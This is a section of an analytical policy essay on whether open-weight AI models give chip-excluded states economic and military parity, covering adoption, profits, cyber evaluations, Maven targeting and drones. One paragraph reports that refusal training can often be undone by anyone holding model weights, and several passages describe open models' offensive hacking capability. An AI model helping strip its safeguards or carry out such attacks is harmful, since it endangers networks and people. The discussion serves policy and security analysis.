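The two countries at the start of this section differed more than fivefold in output because the example treated AI as a perfect replacement for people. In practice, AI replaces people easily in some jobs and barely at all in others. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A high value means that employers can readily swap one kind of labour for the other. With P for the work people do, A for the work AI does and r = 1 − 1/σ, total labour W is:

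W = (½Pʳ + ½Aʳ)^(1/r)

Let P be 1 in both countries, and let A be 10 in the leader and 1 in the follower. The follower's W is then always 1. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the leader's is:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

The leader has ten times as much AI but gets less than twice as much work done, because the AI keeps waiting for people.

Production also needs machines, energy and buildings. The last column of the table assumes that both countries have the same amount of these physical inputs (K), that they account for 40% of production, and that output is W^0.6 × K^0.4.

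| How well AI replaces people | σ | Leader's advantage in labour | Leader's advantage in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Infinite | 5.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Easily | 2 | 4.3 times | 2.4 times |
| Moderately | 1 | 3.2 times | 2.0 times |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Not at all | 0 | None | None |

A tenfold difference in compute can therefore lead to anything from almost no difference in output to a nearly threefold one. Regulation affects which row applies. For example, if the law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis, adding more AI can't increase the number of patients treated beyond the number whose diagnoses doctors can check.

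Shortages of machines and energy may only delay the larger gap. A country with more output can invest more, and if both countries eventually build machines and power plants in proportion to their output, the leader's advantage in output rises to match its advantage in labour. With perfect replacement, the output advantage rises from 2.8 times back to 5.5 times.

Adoption changes the result too. Suppose the leader's businesses put only 30% of their AI to good use and the follower's manage 90%. With perfect replacement and no other limits, the labour gap falls from 5.5 to:

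(1 + 10 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 1 × 0.9) ≈ 2.1

The follower has greatly narrowed the gap by using AI three times as well, but it would have to use AI ten times as well to close the gap.

### Does compute or adoption decide?

Lennart Heim's comparison of AI systems to virtual employees applies near the top of the table, where a country with more chips has a larger workforce. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought went further in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), arguing that a small lead could become a large one. Today, a country can't quickly turn higher output into more human workers. But if AI and robots did most of the work, it could use its output to build more of them, and its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 20% a year and the other by 10%, the faster one would be 2.4 times as large as the other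 after ten years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's economic effects to take decades because companies, professions and laws change slowly. Factories got little benefit from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In one survey they cite, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. On this view, a state's schools and managers matter more than its data centres, and a state with few chips has years to catch up.

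The main disagreement is about whether AI can do the work of fitting AI into an organisation. Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor assume this work mostly takes people. Wei and Solingen, two reviewers of Ding's book, asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly. An agent that can rewrite a company's old software removes one of the usual reasons for delay, and agents need compute. But an agent can't easily change a law or persuade a hospital's staff to trust it.

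The evidence suggests that adoption will be the main limit in most industries for the next few years. Software is the clearest exception. Microsoft reports that developers uploaded changes to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, 78% more often in early 2026 than a year before. Programmers can test an agent's work immediately and rarely need anyone's permission to use it. If other industries come to resemble software, compute will matter more each year, and countries that treated it as unimportant would need years to build data centres.

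#### Are cheap open models enough?

Some people think an excluded state needn't worry much about compute or the best models, because cheap open models can do most useful work. Rhodium Group finds that companies increasingly send routine tasks to open models and keep expensive closed ones for the hardest work. At the prices BCG gives for May 2026, a company that moved 80% of its tokens from GPT-5.5 to Kimi K2.6 would cut its bill by about two-thirds.

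Those companies can still use a closed model for the other 20%, which an excluded state may be unable to do. If that 20% is difficult engineering or drug research, it could be worth more than all the routine work. Cheap models also save the leader money, so their low price is a poor reason to expect excluded states to keep up.

### Who earns the profits

Open weights let a state use a model but don't give it a share in the company that made it. They may even reduce the profits available to anyone, since a host that charges much more than its costs will lose customers to others offering the same model. Users gain from lower prices, and most of the remaining profit goes to whoever owns something scarce, such as chips, data centres or a closed model that nobody else can match.

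American companies own most of these things. According to BCG, the three largest American cloud providers have more than $1.4 trillion in contracted future revenue, much of it from AI. *China's AI Policies* (yjernite, 2026) calculates that in September 2026 the ten largest listed companies in the United States all had a major stake in AI and made up over 35% of the stock market's value. That share overstates the profits from AI, because these companies also sell phones, advertising and much else.

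An excluded state can still earn something by using open models to build products, such as a legal assistant in its own language. Local companies may know the customers better than foreign rivals do. But they would be buying chips from other countries, or smuggled chips at a higher price, so they would keep less of the income than American companies do.

### What each kind of state could expect

China's own companies make the best open weights, so it doesn't need other countries'. It is short of the compute to run them widely, but it has advantages in many of the other inputs AI needs. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to BCG, and has plenty of electricity. If it had 50% more machines and energy than the United States, a twofold American output advantage in the table would fall to about 1.7. China also keeps much of its AI profit at home because it has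 its own developers, hosts and chipmakers, though their low prices limit how much they earn. It could plausibly keep pace in manufacturing while falling behind in work that depends mostly on large numbers of AI agents.

The Gulf states would lose more from exclusion. People in the Emirates already use AI more than people anywhere else, so compute, rather than adoption, would quickly become the main limit. The country could run open models on chips it had already bought, and for a year or two the difference might be small. After that, its chips would age while other countries' stocks grew. The Gulf states have an unusual way to share in the profits, because they have the money to invest in the leading companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the four partners that led Stargate, the American data-centre venture announced in 2025. An agreement that denied the Emirates chips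 might also restrict such investments.

For poor states, electricity, internet access and skills matter more than chips now. A few thousand chips could serve most of the people there who can use AI, and open models are good enough for much of what they would ask. Low wages reduce the gain from replacing labour. A typical coding session with Kimi K3 costs about $4.50, more than a day's income for someone earning $1,000 a year. AI is worth most to these countries where it provides skills they lack, such as specialist medical advice. Exclusion from chips would do them little harm now, but the harm would grow as more of their people got online and learned to use AI.

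## Whether open weights give excluded states military parity

Armed forces use AI for very different kinds of work, so downloading the same model can transform one task and barely affect another. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, sorts military uses by purpose: interpreting intelligence, letting machines act without supervision, and helping commanders decide. For an excluded state, it is more useful to sort them by what they need besides the model.

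| What the task needs most | Examples | What open weights provide |
|---|---|---|
| One capable model and a few servers | Finding flaws in a program, breaking into a network | Most of it, some months late |
| Many copies of the model running at once | Guarding every important network, reading all intercepted messages | The model but not the chips |
| Sensors, current data, weapons and trained staff | Choosing and striking targets, air defence | A small part |

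A use can move to a different row as its scale increases. Breaking into a single network may take one copy of a good model, while attacking or defending a thousand networks takes many copies.

### Why some weapons spread faster than others

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains the spread of new ways of fighting by how much money they require and how much a military must reorganise to use them. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he calls this adoption capacity theory. Cheap innovations that suit existing habits spread quickly, but the first military to adopt an expensive one that threatens careers keeps its advantage for longer because others are slow to follow.

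Aircraft carriers were difficult in both respects. The British navy invented them in 1918 but at first used their planes mainly as spotters for its battleships, on which its admirals had built their careers. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expected military AI to spread faster than a purely military technology such as stealth, unless the most important uses turned out to need secret defence research. His reasons were that AI algorithms are software and that companies develop them for civilian customers. He also expected the first country to adopt AI to get only a limited advantage in most uses. In 2018 he saw the hardware for training as the main obstacle to this spread, since running a finished algorithm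 took far less. That was true of the image-recognition systems he had in mind, and it is still true of one copy of a language model, but not of tens of thousands of agents.

Horowitz also thought some uses would meet more resistance than others. Project Maven, an American programme that began by using AI to analyse drone video, would be easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. Large groups of cheap autonomous aircraft would be harder to adopt because they would make pilots and expensive planes less important. A state with a small or young air force might adopt them more easily, since it has fewer pilots' careers to protect.

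#### The dispute over Horowitz's evidence

Horowitz tested the theory on 233 terrorist groups and found that younger ones, which he took to be more flexible, were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, point out that he counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had broken up long before, so two groups that had each lasted a year could have ages of 1 and 23. They also note that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing began after the September 11 attacks, so some may have formed with that tactic in mind.

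Horowitz replied with a new measure of the groups' age and left out those that had ended before 1987, when suicide bombing was still rare. The Gillis answered that this still couldn't separate a group's ability to adopt the tactic from its wish to. They don't reject the general idea, and their own work found that organisational problems slow the spread of drone warfare. A state that makes little military use of open models may likewise be unable to use them or see no need to.

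#### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, put more weight on the weapons themselves, which they argue have become too complex for rivals to copy quickly, even with stolen plans. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. To copy one, a country needs its own laboratories, test sites and experienced engineers, as well as the original makers' tacit knowledge.

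The evidence comes from two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than ten years' experience of building warships, but it matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years.

China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers accessed about 50 terabytes of American data, including stealth fighter designs, and it spent about $22 billion on jet engines between 2010 and 2015. When its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, the plane still had older, underpowered engines and was easier to detect than the F-22. Even the United States would have had to spend about $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after stopping it.

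Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the argument in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal later that year. China's air force has changed a great deal since then. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and was building 20 a year. By 2025 it had about 300 in service and was building about 120 a year of an improved version, which RUSI considers technologically mature. China also has air-to-air missiles with a longer range than American and European ones. RUSI concludes that Western forces can no longer assume they will have the advantage in the air in the Indo-Pacific.

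The Gillis were right that copying would be slow, since the mature J-20 arrived about 20 years after the F-22. They claimed only that China couldn't catch up in a fraction of the time or at a fraction of the cost, not that it would fail. The later evidence suggests that a country with an enormous industrial base can close much of the gap if it keeps spending for decades, but few excluded states could do that.

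China could also threaten American air power without an exact copy of the F-22. Its missiles can reach air bases and refuelling aircraft 1,000 kilometres away, which would limit how many F-22s could join a battle. The Gillis acknowledged that some weapons for countering advanced forces are comparatively cheap, but expected many others to become more complex.

The difficulty of copying advanced weapons applies only partly to AI. A country that steals the plans for a fighter still has to build the fighter, whereas model weights are a finished product. To use the model in a weapon, though, a state still needs an aircraft or missile to carry it and years of testing to make the two work together.

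### Hacking with one good model

Hacking is probably the military use where open weights would help an excluded state most, because it needs no weapons factory and relatively little hardware. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

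AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The models then attempted a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was new.

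AISI estimates from these results that the open models' lag in hacking is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. This is about the same as their lag in general capability. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But nobody was defending the network, and a real intruder has to avoid setting off alarms.

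In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking skill. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The gap may still widen, because closed models improved sharply in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about 15 tests and finds Claude Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. If open models kept following the earlier trend six to seven months behind, they would match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after its announcement, around mid-2027.

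They could get there sooner. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 came behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at developing attacks on real software flaws. Z.ai also says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Z.ai has an interest in publishing such results, but they agree with AISI's finding that open models are close behind.

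#### How defenders can use the lag

Before open models catch up, companies with access to the best closed models have months to look for flaws in their software and repair them. The easiest flaws to exploit may therefore be gone by the time an excluded state has an open model able to find them.

This works only if the repairs reach users in time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working attacks at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Almost any government could afford that. Software companies can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but many hospitals and factories put off installing updates because they can't easily stop their machines.

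Developers of open models can also limit what they release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin, removing cyberattack material from its training lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Anyone with a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, according to AISI. Leaving material out of the training is probably more durable, but an intelligence agency may have its own material to train the model on.

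Axios reports that in August researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But breaking into a network is only part of a military operation, and attackers also have to know which machines matter and what would happen if they failed. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that the Stuxnet attack, which used malicious software to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges, was extremely hard to carry out. He thinks it may be the most successful attack of its kind, and that people tend to overestimate how easily governments could repeat it. A good open model reduces the programming work, but a government would still need spies and centrifuge specialists.

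### When the number of agents decides

Parrack argues that America's nine-to-one compute advantage would be enough to put several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. If so, an excluded state with a small fraction of China's compute would have even less chance of succeeding.

A simple model shows how far more defenders help. Suppose that both sides search the same software for flaws with equally good models, and that the defender searches nine times as fast. For each flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it first is:

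1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

If the software has 50 serious flaws, the attacker finds about five of them first. The chance that it finds at least one before the defender does is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

A defender with nine times the compute therefore prevents most of the possible attacks but almost certainly not all of them. An attacker with 1% of the defender's compute would find an average of about 0.5 flaws before the defender does, and would have a 39% chance of finding at least one first.

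If the country with nine times the compute attacks instead, it finds about 45 of the 50 flaws first. The weaker country can still do some harm, but it can't protect itself nearly as well as the stronger one.

The model leaves out factors that would help each side. Defenders can read their own source code, and when they find a flaw in a widely used program, they can fix it for everyone. The leading country also has better models. But an attacker can concentrate its agents on one neglected program. American compute is also divided among many companies. A small water utility can't use Google's chips when it is attacked, so a nine-to-one national advantage in compute may do little to protect it.

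#### Reading everything

Intelligence work also benefits from large numbers of agents. Joshi describes how American and Ukrainian staff have combined phone records, radio signals and satellite images into a single picture of the battlefield. AI agents could do much of this analysis, and a state with more agents could analyze more of the data in time to act on it.

Suppose one country has enough AI agents to check satellite images of every possible hiding place for a missile launcher once an hour. A rival with the same images and a ninth as many agents checks each place every nine hours. If a launcher stays in one place for four hours, the first country is sure to look there in time, while the second has a 44% chance (4 ÷ 9). The second country could improve its chances by checking the most likely places first.

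Parrack's argument is stronger for image analysis than for hacking. Intelligence agencies gain a little from every extra image they examine, whereas one missed flaw can be enough to let a hacker in. But agencies still need the images, and most states have few satellites of their own.

### Maven and the war on Iran

Maven, the best-known recent example of AI in war, depended on much more than a model. It began as a project for sorting drone video and has grown into a system, built by the American company Palantir, that helps commanders choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

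One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon hadn't published its findings by November 26.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision. Amodei also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

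Nobody outside the investigation can say how much AI contributed to the deaths, but the possible causes show why a good model isn't enough. If a military's records still list a building as a barracks after it has become a school, a better model working from the same records will make the same mistake. Preventing that mistake takes recent images and staff with the time and authority to question the system's recommendations.

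The speed of the strikes makes that checking harder. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check each target, a thousand targets take 333 hours, or about 14 officers working around the clock for a day. If a proper check takes two hours, the same list needs about 83 officers. A military that hasn't trained that many officers has to strike fewer targets or check them less carefully.

An excluded state could build software like Maven around an open model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro could probably write much of the code. But the state couldn't hit 1,000 targets a day without aircraft, bases and a very large stock of missiles. If it could launch only 20 missiles a day, a longer list of targets wouldn't let it strike more of them, although AI could help it choose the best 20.

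### Open models in the Chinese military

China has most of the equipment that other excluded states lack, and its military researchers have used open models for years. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, including some from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering questions on military subjects. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it in China.

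Chinese military researchers have since moved to domestic models. In October 2025, Reuters found a dozen procurement notices from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model to drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

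These documents show that the Chinese military wants to use open models and is paying for some of the work. They are much weaker evidence that the systems would help in a battle. A program can compare 10,000 scenarios quickly and still be wrong about how the enemy will behave, and China hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

#### What combat experience adds

Russia's air force shows how valuable that experience can be. RUSI estimates that about 130 of its planes were shot down or badly damaged in almost four years of fighting in Ukraine, but considers it a greater threat to NATO than before. Russian crews have flown far more hours, and fighters and ground-based missile units have learned to work together. Russia has also used data from real engagements to improve the software in its air defences.

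RUSI thinks Chinese air-defence missiles have better electronics than Russian ones but may be less mature because China lacks such data. China has tried to make up for its shortage of experience by making its exercises more realistic and hiring former Western aircrew to train its pilots. An open model could help analyse the exercises, but it can't supply measurements that were never taken.

### Small models in drones

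Drones are the clearest example of a weapon that a cheap model can improve without a data centre. Pilots in Ukraine steer small attack drones through a video link, which the enemy can jam as the drone gets close. Engineers on both sides have therefore added image recognition that runs on the drone and guides it to the target after the link fails.

Joshi told ChinaTalk that average pilots hit the target with about 15% to 20% of their drones, and elite units with up to 75%. With AI guidance over the last stretch of the flight, the rate was above 80% after about 30 minutes of training. At those rates, AI guidance would let an average unit make the same number of hits with a quarter of the drones or fewer.

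These figures come from Joshi's conversations with operators and manufacturers, and manufacturers may be too optimistic about their own products. The enemy can also use smoke, decoys and nets. But even a much smaller improvement would matter to an army with few experienced pilots, and it doesn't require the best language model. Export controls on AI chips would do little to stop it, because a model that only has to recognise vehicles can run on a much weaker processor.

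Horowitz calls the result "precise mass", meaning that almost any country can now afford large numbers of accurate weapons. The number a country can build still depends on its factories, explosives, motors and batteries. A state that can build 100,000 drones a year gets far more from the same guidance software than one that can build 1,000. The technology also works less well in some places, such as underwater, where drones are hard to coordinate because radio signals barely travel.

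Both sides can usually get the same software, too. Horowitz compares this kind of change to the spread of the machine gun, which helped attackers when only they had it but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War once both sides did. Cheap guided drones may likewise help a weak state hold its ground without helping it win.

### Harm, deterrence and parity

A state can deter a stronger country without matching it militarily, by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gains. Suppose the stronger country values the gains from an attack at 10 and expects losses of 4. If thousands of guided drones raise those expected losses to 12, the attack no longer makes sense, even if the stronger country could inflict losses of 100 in return.

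Drones suit deterrence because a state can show them in exercises. Hacking suits it less well because a state can't easily prove that it could shut down a rival's power grid without showing the rival what to repair. The next software update may also close a hidden way into a network. Open weights may therefore add more to a state's power to do harm by hacking than to its power to deter.

Neighbouring states, rebels and criminals can download the same models. A government could become better able to hurt a distant great power without becoming any safer from its neighbours. If its software is old and its agencies have few security staff, it could become more vulnerable to attack.

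To reach military parity, an excluded state would have to protect its own networks, find and strike targets about as well as the leaders do, and keep up as they develop new weapons. Horowitz mentions that more advanced AI could lead to better stealth materials and new ways of detecting submarines. Open models are weaker in science than in programming, and a state would also need laboratories and test ranges to turn a discovery into a weapon.

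Better submarine detection would be especially serious for states that rely on submarines for nuclear retaliation. Horowitz doubts that an AI breakthrough would suddenly make a nuclear deterrent worthless, or that a country could be certain enough of this to act on it. A nuclear-armed state could probably deter a direct attack even if its AI were several years behind, but mostly because of its missiles and submarines.

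Among the states that face export controls, China comes closest to military parity, mainly because it has spent decades building aircraft, missiles and sensors. A Gulf state could buy many of these if its suppliers agreed, and AI could partly make up for its small population. A poor state could afford some drones and a few servers, which might make it harder to invade but wouldn't let it fight far from its borders.

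If countries agreed to cut an excluded state off from chips, they could limit how many AI agents it runs and make it harder for that state to match their military forces. But they couldn't withdraw the models it had already downloaded, so their own hospitals and power companies would still need protection from hackers using those models.
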